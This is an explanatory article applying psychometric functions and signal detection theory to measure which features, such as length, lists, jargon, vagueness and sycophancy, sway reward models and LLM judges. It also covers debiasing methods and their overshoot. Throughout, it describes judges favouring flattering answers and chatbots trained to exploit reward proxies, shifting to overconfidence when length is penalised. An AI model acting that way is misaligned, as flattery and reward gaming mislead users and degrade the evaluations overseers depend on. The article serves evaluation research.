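# Psychophysical threshold methods for finding which features drive reward models and LLM judges

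## Thresholds, psychometric curves and signal detection, applied to models that state preferences

Developers of language models often use another model to judge which of two answers is better, both during training, to steer a chatbot towards answers that people like, and during evaluation, to rank finished systems. The verdict alone does not show which difference between the answers decided it. The preferred answer may be more accurate, but it may also be longer, have more bullet points or agree more warmly with the user.

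Psychophysics is the branch of experimental psychology that relates physical stimuli to people's responses. To find out what a listener can hear, an experimenter changes one property of a sound by known amounts and measures how large the change must be to affect the listener's answers. The experimenter also checks whether the listener favors one answer regardless of the sound. A tester can apply the same method to a model that states preferences by changing one property of an answer in measured steps and finding how large the change must be to alter the model's verdict. That property might be the *intended quality*, which the tester names in advance as what the model should respond to, such as factual accuracy. It might also be a *proxy feature*, such as length or flattery, which tends to accompany the intended quality but is distinct from it.

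Asking the model for its reasons would take less work, but the reasons it gives may not be what determined its verdict. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *RightDiff* that a judge trained only for correct verdicts can reach them for the wrong reasons, relying on length or formatting and then writing a plausible criterion to fit. They instead train the judge to list the differences between two answers, sort them into material and immaterial ones, and draw its criteria only from the material ones. The list is still text generated by the judge, so someone would have to vary the differences to learn which ones affect the verdict.

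### Reward models and LLM judges

A *reward model* takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Developers train it to predict which answers people prefer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this learned model of human preferences replaces the environment, which supplies the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. To build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI trained a reward model on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts and then used another 31,000 prompts to train the chatbot to score well on it. The chatbot can therefore learn to produce a proxy feature that raises the score.

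Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry rule, which turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. A gap of 0 gives a probability of .50, a gap of 1 gives .73 and a gap of 3 gives .95. Adding ten points to both scores does not change the probability, which is why *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cautions against reading the absolute score as a probability that the answer is correct. Training adjusts the model until the rule assigns high probability to the choices people made. The label for each choice does not record which aspects of the two answers decided it or how much each one counted, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) identifies this as a source of error. If people tended to choose accurate answers and the accurate answers also tended to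 be long, a model can fit the labels by rewarding length.

An *LLM judge* is a general-purpose language model prompted to score an answer or to choose the better of two. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) treats reward models and LLM judges in one framework. In it, a reward model maps a question and one answer to a number, and an LLM judge maps a question and two answers to a choice. The paper lists five proxy features that either may rely on too heavily: length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness.

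For measurement, the most important difference between reward models and LLM judges is how they behave when the same input is repeated. A reward model computes its score in a single pass through the network, so the same input returns the same score, apart from hardware rounding. The σ in the Bradley–Terry rule describes variation among the people who supplied the labels, not variation in the model's score.

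LLM judges sometimes give different verdicts on exactly the same input, and this variation is *call noise*. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts twice at temperature zero, the setting that should remove randomness from the output. The overall score moved by about one point between runs, yet the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of prompts. It changed on 43.4% of prompts with no margin between the answers, against roughly 5% of those with the widest margins. A psychophysicist would expect this pattern, because human responses also vary most where the difference is hard to tell. The amount of variation also depends on the judge. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, reran four judges ten times each and found flip rates from 0.13% to 9.7%. The two studies' figures are not directly comparable, because Yorke built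 each outcome from two verdicts, one per answer order.

### The psychometric function

In a *forced choice* between two stimuli, the observer has to pick one, even when they seem alike. This removes the option of staying silent in doubtful cases, which cautious observers would use more than bold ones. The *method of constant stimuli* then fixes a handful of differences in advance, presents each of them many times in mixed order, and records how often the observer picks a given stimulus at each difference. The result is a *psychometric function*, the curve that gives the probability of a choice as the difference grows. A common form is

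P(A chosen) = σ(β(Δ − μ)),

where Δ is the difference between the stimuli, β sets the steepness and μ the position of the curve.

Two numbers summarise the curve. The *point of subjective equality* (PSE) is the difference at which both choices are equally likely, which is Δ = μ because σ(0) = .50. An unbiased observer has a PSE of zero, and any other value indicates a bias towards one option. The *just-noticeable difference* (JND) is the distance from the PSE to the point where the observer chooses A 75% of the time. Setting σ(x) = .75 gives x = ln(.75/.25) = ln 3, so the JND equals ln 3 / β, or about 1.10 / β, and is smaller when the curve is steeper.

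Suppose a tester shows a judge pairs of answers that differ in the number of factual errors, always placing answer A second. Let Δ be how many fewer errors A has than the other answer. If the fitted curve has β = 0.55 and μ = 1, then the PSE is one error and the JND is 1.10 / 0.55 = 2 errors. The judge therefore chooses A half the time when A has one error fewer, and 75% of the time when it has three fewer, which is the PSE plus the JND. Another judge with β = 0.275 and μ = 0 has no position bias, but its JND is four errors.

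| Errors by which A is better (Δ) | A chosen by the sharp but biased judge (JND 2, PSE 1) | A chosen by the blunt but unbiased judge (JND 4, PSE 0) |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 6% | 25% |
| −2 | 16% | 37% |
| 0 | 37% | 50% |
| 2 | 63% | 63% |
| 4 | 84% | 75% |

A tester who used only pairs that differ by two errors would see both judges choose the better answer 63% of the time and might conclude that the judges were equivalent. Distinguishing bias from low sensitivity requires testing several differences, both positive and negative.

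In *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator*, Lilljebjörn, Kharrazi and colleagues (2026) measured both quantities in professional truck testers. The drivers felt pairs of simulated full-throttle starts, the second between 4% and 12% stronger or weaker than the first, and had to say which way it had changed. For the nine drivers who finished, the mean JND was 5.4% and the mean PSE was −1.9%. The negative PSE means that the second start felt stronger than it was. A logistic curve with these two values predicts that a driver who feels two identical starts will call the second one stronger about 60% of the time. Lilljebjörn and colleagues attribute this bias to the fading impression of the first start. Whatever its cause, it is an order effect, and LLM judges have order effects too.

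The truck study also shows the risk of small samples. Each driver completed only 20 pairs per simulator setting, which Lilljebjörn and colleagues call too few in hindsight, and the JND estimates for single settings ranged from 0.92% to 24%. They chose the differences with a staircase, a procedure that picks each stimulus based on the previous responses, and then fitted the curve.

A JND also depends on the stimulus level at which it is measured. For many human senses, it grows roughly in proportion to the stimulus (Weber's law), so people respond more to percentage changes than to absolute ones. A JND of 50 words measured on 200-word answers may therefore not hold for 2,000-word answers.

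The psychometric function has the same mathematical form as the Bradley–Terry rule. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the rule by assuming that the difference between two fixed scores carries random noise with a logistic distribution. The higher-scoring answer then wins with probability σ(score gap). Setting the score gap to β(Δ − μ) gives the psychometric function. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends using a Bradley–Terry model with an added constant for answer position rather than plain average win rates. That constant shifts the break-even point, as μ does.

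On a single prompt, a reward model's choice flips once as Δ rises, at the step where A's score overtakes B's. A smooth curve appears only when the tester pools many prompts with different flipping points, and the JND then reflects how widely those points scatter. One can also calculate a JND from the scores themselves. If every extra bullet point adds 0.2 to the score, the Bradley–Terry probability reaches 75% at ln 3 / 0.2, or about 5.5 extra bullet points. This second JND is the model's prediction about people, and it can differ greatly from the pooled one. Anyone reporting a reward model's JND should specify which of the two they are giving.

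Few experiments on preference models vary a single feature in fixed steps. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) comes close by testing judges of spoken answers with clips at set loudness levels, from 6 decibels below the reference to 6 above. Every judge that compared clips in pairs preferred the version with 6 decibels added, but the preference often did not show when clips were scored one at a time. This supports using forced choice, at least where the scoring scale is coarse enough that both clips get the same score.

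Psychophysical testing of artificial agents is older than LLM judges. Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2018) built *Psychlab*, a virtual laboratory where a reinforcement learning agent and a human could take the same visual tests. The agent's psychometric function for small shapes had the usual S-shape, but its acuity was worse than the human's even when both saw the same low-resolution image.

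### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory also separates sensitivity from bias, but for stimuli that come in two kinds instead of graded steps. A signal is present on some trials and absent on others, and the observer answers yes or no on each trial. The *hit rate* H is the share of yes answers on signal trials, and the *false-alarm rate* F is the share of yes answers on no-signal trials.

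The theory assumes that each trial gives the observer some amount of evidence, which varies from trial to trial in a bell curve. Signal trials have a higher average than no-signal trials. Put the two averages at +d′/2 and −d′/2, measured in units of the curves' spread, and let the observer answer yes whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off c. Then H = Φ(d′/2 − c) and F = Φ(−d′/2 − c), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Applying its inverse, z, to both and solving gives

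d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

*Sensitivity* (d′) is how much the evidence differs between the two kinds of trial. The *criterion* (c) is how much evidence the observer requires before saying yes. It is positive when the observer is reluctant to say yes and negative when the observer says yes readily.

Huang and Ferreira (2020) give a small example in *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments*. A reader judges 25 acceptable and 25 unacceptable sentences, and accepts 20 of the acceptable ones and 10 of the unacceptable ones. The hit rate H is .80 and the false-alarm rate F is .40, so the formulas give d′ = 0.842 + 0.253 = 1.095 and c = −0.294. The reader can tell the two kinds apart to some extent and leans towards accepting sentences.

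Two observers with nearly the same sensitivity can behave very differently:

| Observer | H | F | d′ | c | Accuracy, signal on half the trials | Accuracy, signal on 90% of trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | .84 | .16 | 1.99 | 0 | 84% | 84% |
| Ready to say yes | .98 | .50 | 2.05 | −1.03 | 74% | 93% |

On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of trial, the balanced observer scores ten points higher. On a test made up of signal trials, the order reverses, although neither observer has changed. Accuracy depends on sensitivity, the criterion and the mix of test items, so an accuracy figure alone cannot be attributed to any one of them.

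For a judge that compares two answers, let "yes" mean "the first answer is better". A hit is then a choice of the first answer when it really is better, and a false alarm is a choice of the first answer when the second is better. The necessary counts often exist already. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) computes, for pairs that include an answer from the model Alpaca-13B, how often a judge agrees with people when they prefer Alpaca's answer and how often it agrees when they prefer the other one. With "Alpaca's answer is better" as the yes response, the former rate is H, and one minus the latter is F. A criterion away from zero would then show a lean for or against Alpaca's answers as such. (Textbooks divide d′ by √2 when each trial shows two stimuli, to make it comparable with tasks that show one. The division does not alter a comparison between judges on the same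 task.)

Language models can be about equally accurate but err in opposite directions. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined two models on a benchmark of decisions about whether to call an external tool. The models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had balanced accuracies of .65 and .64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. The main fault of both is a badly placed criterion, which more training in recognising when a tool is useful would not address.

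Dong and colleagues also connect the two frameworks. They wrote questions with a computed amount of evidence for "yes", ΔU, and fitted the curve σ(a(ΔU − τ)), in which the slope a represents sensitivity and the crossing point τ represents the criterion. The crossing point correlated almost perfectly with the signal-detection ratio c/d′ (r = .999). But the curve fitted less well than this correlation suggests, because most models' yes-rates jumped at a single point and were flat on either side. A step function predicted new answers as well as the logistic curve did. A slope and a crossing point can be computed for data of any shape, which is a reason to plot the raw proportions before trusting a JND.

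The formulas for d′ and c also assume that a pure change of bias moves c but not d′. *Represented but misread* (2026) found this roughly true of language models' judgments. Changing the order of the answer options shifted the criterion by 0.78 on average and d′ by 0.16. The formulas further assume that the evidence has the same spread on both kinds of trial. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three models on factual questions and found unequal spreads in all 42 conditions. When spreads differ, the d′ calculated from a single pair of H and F shifts somewhat with the criterion, so a gap as small as the one between 1.99 and 2.05 means little. Cacioli's models answered questions rather than comparing answers, so the finding of unequal spreads may not hold for preference judges.

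Separating sensitivity from the decision criterion matters most when someone tries to repair a judge. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) considers judges that declare a winner between two answers of equal quality. A stricter prompt can reduce these false preferences either by making the judge require more evidence or by making it less able to tell answers apart, in which case it also misses real differences. To claim that the new prompt preserved sensitivity, a tester has to show that d′ or the slope stayed within a margin fixed beforehand, not merely fail to detect a drop.

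## Rewriting one feature at a time to see what moves a reward model

Fitting a psychometric function requires pairs of answers that differ in only one property. Such pairs are harder to make with text than with sounds, because lengthening an answer also changes its wording and often its content. Researchers studying what reward models respond to have worked mostly on making clean pairs, and much less on varying the size of the difference in graded steps.

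### Why a comparison of averages fails

The easiest test uses unpaired answers. A tester labels each answer in a collection as having or lacking some feature, then subtracts the average reward of the answers without it from the average reward of those with it. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) calls this the naive estimator and shows how it goes wrong when features are correlated.

Suppose a reward model ignores sentiment but takes two points off any film review with typos. In the tester's data, 60% of negative reviews and 10% of positive ones have typos. Positive reviews then score 0.5 × 2 = 1 point higher on average, and the tester wrongly concludes that the model rewards positive sentiment. More data would not help, because the estimate would converge to 1, but the true effect of sentiment is 0.

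The tester actually wants to know how the reward changes when one feature changes and the rest of the answer stays put. Statisticians call this an average treatment effect:

ATE = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))].

X is a prompt, Y(1) an answer with the feature, Y(0) the same answer without it, R the reward, and E the average over prompts and answers. Reber and colleagues also estimate the effect separately for answers that originally had the feature and for answers that lacked it. The two effects can differ. For example, removing the useful content from a good answer may lower the reward more than adding some to a poor answer raises it.

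### The second rewrite

Each answer exists in only one version, so Reber and colleagues use GPT-4o to write a second. They instruct it to change one feature, for example by making the answer longer, and to change nothing else. GPT-4o still makes other changes, such as correcting typos.

RATE demonstrates the problem with a feature that should not affect a reward model's score: whether a film review starts with a vowel. One badly misspelt review opens with "It" and scores −7.6. GPT-4o's rewrite opens with "Great", but it also corrects the spelling, and it scores −5.6. Comparing the two suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points. RATE therefore rewrites the rewrite to start with a vowel again. This second rewrite opens with "It", keeps the correct spelling and also scores −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that the opening vowel has no effect on the score.

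In general, let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of answer y that sets the feature to w (1 for present, 0 for absent). The estimated effect for a single answer is

- R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if the original has the feature,
- R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if it does not.

Neither line uses the original answer's reward. Averaging over all answers gives the treatment effect if two assumptions hold. The first is that the rewriter's unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. The second is that the reward is a sum f + g, where f depends on the feature and on whatever the rewriter leaves alone, and g depends on the properties it changes unintentionally. The average of g is then the same in both rewrites and cancels, which leaves f(1) − f(0). Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased under these conditions and that its error shrinks with the square root of the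 sample size.

If the first assumption fails, g no longer cancels. Suppose GPT-4o adds bullet points whenever it lengthens an answer and removes them whenever it shortens one. The estimated reward for length then includes the reward for bullets, and a larger sample does not remove this error.

A failure of the second assumption is less serious, because the estimate is still a real effect, though only for text as GPT-4o writes it. For example, a reward model might penalise length only in badly spelt answers. GPT-4o's versions are all well spelt, so RATE would find no effect of length, although the original texts would have shown one. The estimate for GPT-4o's text may still be more useful to a tester who worries about what chatbots write.

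### What RATE found

A single estimate is not enough to tell whether the assumptions hold. But a feature's true effect cannot depend on what the feature happens to correlate with in the test data, so an estimate that changes with those correlations is wrong. Reber and colleagues built three tests on this idea.

- They added typos only to film reviews that start with a vowel, in a growing share of the words, and scored the reviews with the open reward model FsfairX. The naive estimate and the single-rewrite estimate drifted further below zero as the typos increased. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.
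- They replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, which should be indifferent to length, and sampled about 9,000 reviews so that the share of long ones among the positive reviews rose from 50% to 100%. The naive estimate moved strongly, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly negative, and the double-rewrite estimate did not move.
- They estimated the effect of helpfulness on the reward model ArmoRM with 5,148 answers from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings, while making helpful answers increasingly complex. The effect should be positive and constant. The naive estimate grew, and both rewrite-based estimates stayed nearly level.

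On real data, the naive comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' well-known length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. They also found that a reward model trained to reduce several biases, including length bias, improved on FsfairX by less than the naive comparison indicates.

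The paper prints eight randomly drawn answers from the question forum ELI5 with their ArmoRM scores, so readers can recalculate the effect of length. With a single rewrite, the longer version scores higher in all eight cases, by 0.019 on average, on scores ranging from about 0.08 to 0.17. With the double rewrite, it scores higher in five of eight, by 0.002 on average with a standard error of 0.003. Eight answers are too few to prove much, but they show how much the estimated effect of length can depend on the choice of comparison.

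One long comment about leaving the website Digg scored 0.137, then 0.113 after GPT-4o shortened it and 0.110 after GPT-4o lengthened it again. GPT-4o could pad the short version but probably could not restore the details it had cut. For answers that were long to begin with, RATE therefore measures something close to the effect of padding. Most people who complain of length bias mean padding, but in practice long answers often contain more information as well.

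Threshold work faces two further limits. The first is that some texts can't be rewritten naturally to include a given feature. When GPT-4o had to give a neutral question about folding clothes a negative tone, it wrote a question about whether they should be "annoyingly the same size". The second is that RATE treats every feature as present or absent, so it gives one number per feature instead of a curve showing how reward changes with the feature's strength.

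### Five features, one hundred queries each

Bharadwaj and colleagues used the double rewrite to test reward models and LLM judges on their five proxy features. They tested length, list structure and jargon on 100 queries from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They tested agreement with the user (sycophancy) on 100 queries they generated, which state opinions such as that modern art is lazy. They tested vagueness on 100 questions about language-technology research, 78 of them written by people.

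GPT-4o answered each query, rewrote the answer to strengthen the feature, and then rewrote that version to weaken it again. Three people compared each pair, and their majority vote counted as the human preference. They came from an online panel, except that three of the authors judged the vagueness pairs because those questions required expertise.

The *skew rate* is the share of pairs in which the evaluator prefers the answer with more of the feature:

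Skew = (1/N) Σ 1[Δsᵢ > 0],

where Δsᵢ is the score of the answer with more of the feature minus the score of the other one, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The *miscalibration rate* is the share of pairs in which the evaluator and the human majority disagree:

Miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |1[Δsᵢ > 0] − hᵢ|,

where hᵢ is 1 if the majority preferred the answer with more of the feature. Despite its name, this second measure has nothing to do with whether stated probabilities are accurate.

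The four reward models range from 2 to 27 billion parameters. The three judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were strong models in early 2025 but are well behind today's. The table shows the reward models' average skew and the changes, in percentage points, after the corrective fine-tuning described below. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Feature | Skew, reward models | Skew, people | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
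|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Sycophancy | slightly below people | about 50% | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

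A high skew can match human preferences. Reward models nearly always preferred the list, but so did people, and the two disagreed on only about 13% of pairs. On sycophancy, the reward models chose the agreeable answer about as often as people did, yet they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs because they chose it in different cases. On jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half. A model that picked the jargon-heavy answer at random 47.5% of the time would disagree with people on about 48.5% of pairs, so the reward models did no better than chance on jargon. The LLM judges differed most from people on length and vagueness, and they preferred the sycophantic answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs.

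The human votes on length are also unreliable. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so it cannot fall below 67%. For length the rate is 71.9%, which means only about 16% of the votes were unanimous. Three people tossing coins would be unanimous 25% of the time, though participants could also declare a tie, which lowers unanimity somewhat. Three other participants might well have produced a different majority on many of these pairs, and no evaluator can reliably agree with labels that would change if the vote were repeated. About 57% of the votes on vagueness were unanimous, but those voters knew the hypothesis.

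The appendix gives identical instructions for undoing list structure and undoing sycophancy. Both ask for the removal of language that agrees with the user. This is probably a copying error, but it needs checking, because if GPT-4o really received that instruction, many of the "unstructured" answers kept their lists.

### Training the preference away

All four reward models were trained on the same public dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs. In a sample of 2,500 of these pairs, annotators chose the list 65.5% of the time when only one answer was a list. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. The reward models appear to have amplified these preferences. On the rewritten pairs, the features correlated at +0.36 on average with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's.

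Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore tried counterfactual fine-tuning. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the chosen answer. Training on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature reduced average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on the general benchmark RewardBench hardly changed.

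The averages don't show how much the results varied by feature. The interval for the change in miscalibration excludes zero only for jargon and vagueness. These intervals treat the scores before and after as independent samples, but the scores come from the same pairs, so a paired analysis would probably give narrower intervals. Miscalibration rose slightly for structure and sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the reward models had not overvalued either feature before. The training pairs make that outcome likely. In each pair, the rejected answer was already worse and now has the feature as well, so the model learns that the feature goes with losing answers but not how much it should count.

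### What one strong dose cannot show

With 100 pairs, a skew of 60% has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 4.9 points, so its 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%. The length skew of 60.1% alone is therefore barely distinguishable from indifference. Narrowing the interval to ±3 points would take about 1,000 pairs. A sample of 100 is enough to establish the gap between the reward models' 60.1% and people's 33.7%, but not a ten-point difference between two features.

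Averaging over four reward models helps less than it seems. The models scored the same pairs and learned from the same data, so their choices are correlated. If the correlation were 0.6 (an assumed figure), the 400 verdicts would carry as much information as about 143 independent ones, and the interval would still be ±8 points. Results from these four models are also limited evidence about reward models trained on other data. LLM judges add another source of noise because their verdicts can vary between repeated calls.

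Skew also doesn't measure the size of a score difference. A lead of 0.01 and a lead of 5 count the same, but they affect training very differently. Developers usually train a chatbot to raise its reward while a penalty of strength k keeps it close to its starting point. Ideally, this training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(R/k), where R is the answer's reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With k = 0.5, a lead of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by 1.2, and a lead of 2 multiplies them by 55. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) proves that multiplying all scores by a positive constant changes the chatbot that training produces but leaves every ranking the same, so a measure that only counts wins cannot detect the change.

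The main limitation for measuring a threshold is that each query tests only one size of change. The instruction was to make the answer "longer" but did not specify by how much. For jargon, GPT-4o had to replace technical terms in the weaker version with words any layperson would understand, so that version was not a neutral baseline. Such pairs contrast two extremes, so they cannot show where a model's response to a feature begins or levels off.

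Two reward models can give the same result at one padding length but respond differently at others. Suppose two invented models, A and B, both prefer answers with 300 extra words of padding to the originals on 80% of prompts. Model A gives a bonus that grows linearly over the first 60 extra words and then stays constant. Model B gives no bonus for the first 200 extra words, after which its bonus grows linearly without limit. If each bonus b is defined so that the padded version wins on a share 1 / (1 + e^(−b)) of prompts, both bonuses equal ln 4 ≈ 1.39 at 300 words.

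| Extra words | Padded version wins, model A | Padded version wins, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 67% | 50% |
| 60 | 80% | 50% |
| 200 | 80% | 50% |
| 250 | 80% | 67% |
| **300 (the tested dose)** | **80%** | **80%** |
| 400 | 80% | 94% |
| 600 | 80% | 99.6% |

The skew is identical, but the just-noticeable difference, counted from zero extra words, is 48 words for model A and 279 for model B. A 50-word difference between two chatbots' answers will therefore tilt the comparison only under model A. In training, model A stops adding reward for padding after 60 words, while model B keeps adding it for as long as the chatbot keeps writing. A developer would want to fix these two faults differently, but a test at 300 words can't distinguish them.

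### How reward varies with length

In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on a public dataset of human preferences, then trained a small network to predict each answer's reward from its length alone. Reward rose almost in a straight line for short answers, flattened for longer ones and in some cases dipped slightly for the longest. Lamparth and colleagues, citing this result, put the bend at roughly 100 tokens, or about 75 English words. Real reward models may therefore look more like model A than model B.

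But this curve is observational, so it has the same defect as the naive estimator. Very short answers may score badly because they are unhelpful, and the curve would then rise steeply at the start even if length itself had no effect on the reward. Zhao and colleagues also trained their network to maximise its correlation with the reward. Rescaling the predictions does not change this correlation, so the fit recovers the curve's shape but not its height in units of reward. Computing a JND requires that height, and measuring it would take RATE's controlled rewriting at a series of lengths, which neither study attempted.

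In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested reward models with correct answers of two controlled lengths. They had a language model write three answers to each of a set of school mathematics questions: a concise correct one (171 words on average), a verbose correct one (477 words) and a wrong one (184 words). They then counted how often each of five reward models scored each correct answer above the wrong one. An unbiased model should do equally well with the concise and verbose versions.

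None of the five did. An older model based on DeBERTa performed at chance with concise answers and much better with verbose ones, the classic length bias. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was verbose, and sometimes scored a wrong answer higher because it was shorter. Their developers had curated the training data against verbosity and apparently overcorrected. Because the direction of the bias differs between reward models, the average over several can be near zero even when none of them is neutral.

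### Agreement with the user as a criterion

Fein and colleagues tested other features on the same models. When a correct answer opened with an admission of uncertainty, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Their sycophancy test is the most informative here because it separates justified from unjustified agreement. They kept only questions that a reward model answered correctly without a suggestion from the user, then added a right or wrong suggestion and recorded how often the model gave the suggested answer the highest reward.

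The rates of agreement with correct and wrong suggestions are a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, so the formulas for d′ and c apply, although Fein and colleagues do not use them. The AllenAI model agreed with 99.6% of correct suggestions and 58.3% of wrong ones, which gives d′ = 2.44 and c = −1.43. Skywork-Qwen-8B agreed with 95.9% and 23.7%, which gives d′ = 2.46 and c = −0.51. The two models distinguish correct suggestions from wrong ones about equally well, but the AllenAI model is much more inclined to agree. The DeBERTa model agreed with 60.2% of correct suggestions and 63.3% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about zero. A developer could in principle improve the AllenAI model's judgments by shifting its criterion, but this would not help DeBERTa.

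Shifting it has proved difficult. Fein and colleagues looked for a direction in each model's internal activations that separates answers with a feature from answers without it, then removed the component along that direction. The method reduced the biases for length, uncertainty and answer position with little loss of general accuracy. It did not work for sycophancy, because whatever reduced agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or had some other drawback.

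### Corrections that overshoot

Corrections for length can also be too strong. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares several on RM-Bench. This benchmark has an easy split, where the better answer has the more elaborate style (longer, with more formatting), and a hard split, where the worse answer does. A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward per character. A length regression estimates the expected reward at each length and subtracts it. If "yes" means judging the more elaborate answer to be better, the hit rate H is the accuracy on the easy split, and the false-alarm rate F is one minus the accuracy on the hard split. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies.

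| Reward model | Correction | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | none | 88.4% | 50.2% | 1.19 | −0.60 |
| FsfairX | length penalty | 82.4% | 40.5% | 1.17 | −0.34 |
| FsfairX | length regression | 59.6% | 19.9% | 1.09 | +0.30 |
| GRM | none | 86.7% | 54.3% | 1.00 | −0.61 |
| GRM | length penalty | 84.0% | 48.8% | 1.03 | −0.48 |
| GRM | length regression | 69.5% | 33.0% | 0.95 | −0.04 |

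The corrections barely changed sensitivity but shifted the criterion substantially. Before correction, both models favoured the elaborate answer equally. The same regression then left GRM almost neutral and gave FsfairX a bias against elaborate answers. FsfairX's overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%, so a developer looking only at that figure would have concluded that the regression had no effect. The small differences in d′ deserve little weight, but unequal spreads can't easily explain a shift of 0.90 in c.

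### Pressure that moves to another feature

Correcting one feature can also disturb others. Shinoda and colleagues tested their own method, which suppresses five style features at once by fixing the activations of fewer than 2% of the model's neurons. Accuracy fell by about one point on pairs where the better answer had fewer paragraphs, even though paragraph count was one of the five features. They suspect that the corrections interfere with each other.

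Lamparth and colleagues study this kind of side effect, which they call reward bias substitution. Because proxy features correlate with each other, a chatbot that no longer gains reward from one may drift towards another. In their main experiment, they trained a small chatbot, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, against a leading reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens of answer. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

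Average length fell from 204 tokens with no penalty to 170 with the strongest, as intended, and accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU held steady at about 61%. But the chatbot's stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%, and its accuracy on the open-ended quiz TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. The middle setting gave intermediate values that were mostly within the noise.

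Lamparth and colleagues attribute the shift to reward models' tendency to score hedged answers lower and to the demand for brevity, which removes the hedges. That is plausible, but they did not measure whether the reward for confidence matters more after the penalty. A chatbot that learned to answer with less care would also lose accuracy on open questions. The experiment covers one chatbot, one reward model and one set of prompts, and the interval for the lowest TriviaQA figure is wide, from 29% to 52%.

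The theoretical argument does not depend on this experiment. If a reward is the sum of length, confidence and true quality, and a chatbot's answers vary in all three according to a normal distribution, then removing length from the reward changes the trained chatbot's average confidence by −s₁₂/k and its average quality by −s₁₃/k. Here k is again the strength of the penalty for leaving the starting point, s₁₂ is the covariance of length with confidence among the chatbot's answers before training, and s₁₃ is the covariance of length with quality among the same answers. If the longer answers tend to be less confident, s₁₂ is negative, and removing length from the reward makes the trained chatbot more confident. If the longer answers tend to be better, s₁₃ is positive, and removing length lowers quality.

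A developer cannot determine either covariance from a fixed set of test answers that came from another source. Lamparth and colleagues construct four starting chatbots for which every benchmark score of the reward model is identical, before and after the correction. The chatbots differ in the effect of the correction, which is measured by comparing a chatbot trained on the corrected reward with the same chatbot trained on the uncorrected one. The correction raises the first chatbot's true quality without shifting its confidence, raises the second's quality but shifts its confidence, lowers the third's quality and shifts its confidence, and lowers the fourth's quality without shifting its confidence. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to examine what the chatbot writes after training, or at least which of its answers the corrected reward model selects.

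They did the latter with the length regression from the table above, having five reward models each choose among 64 answers per prompt. Across all prompts together, the regression cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, it raised the average from 0.10 to 0.12, and in one model the correlation flipped from +0.07 to −0.14. The same-prompt result is the one that matters, because a reward model in use only chooses among answers to the same prompt. Rewritten pairs also compare answers to the same prompt.

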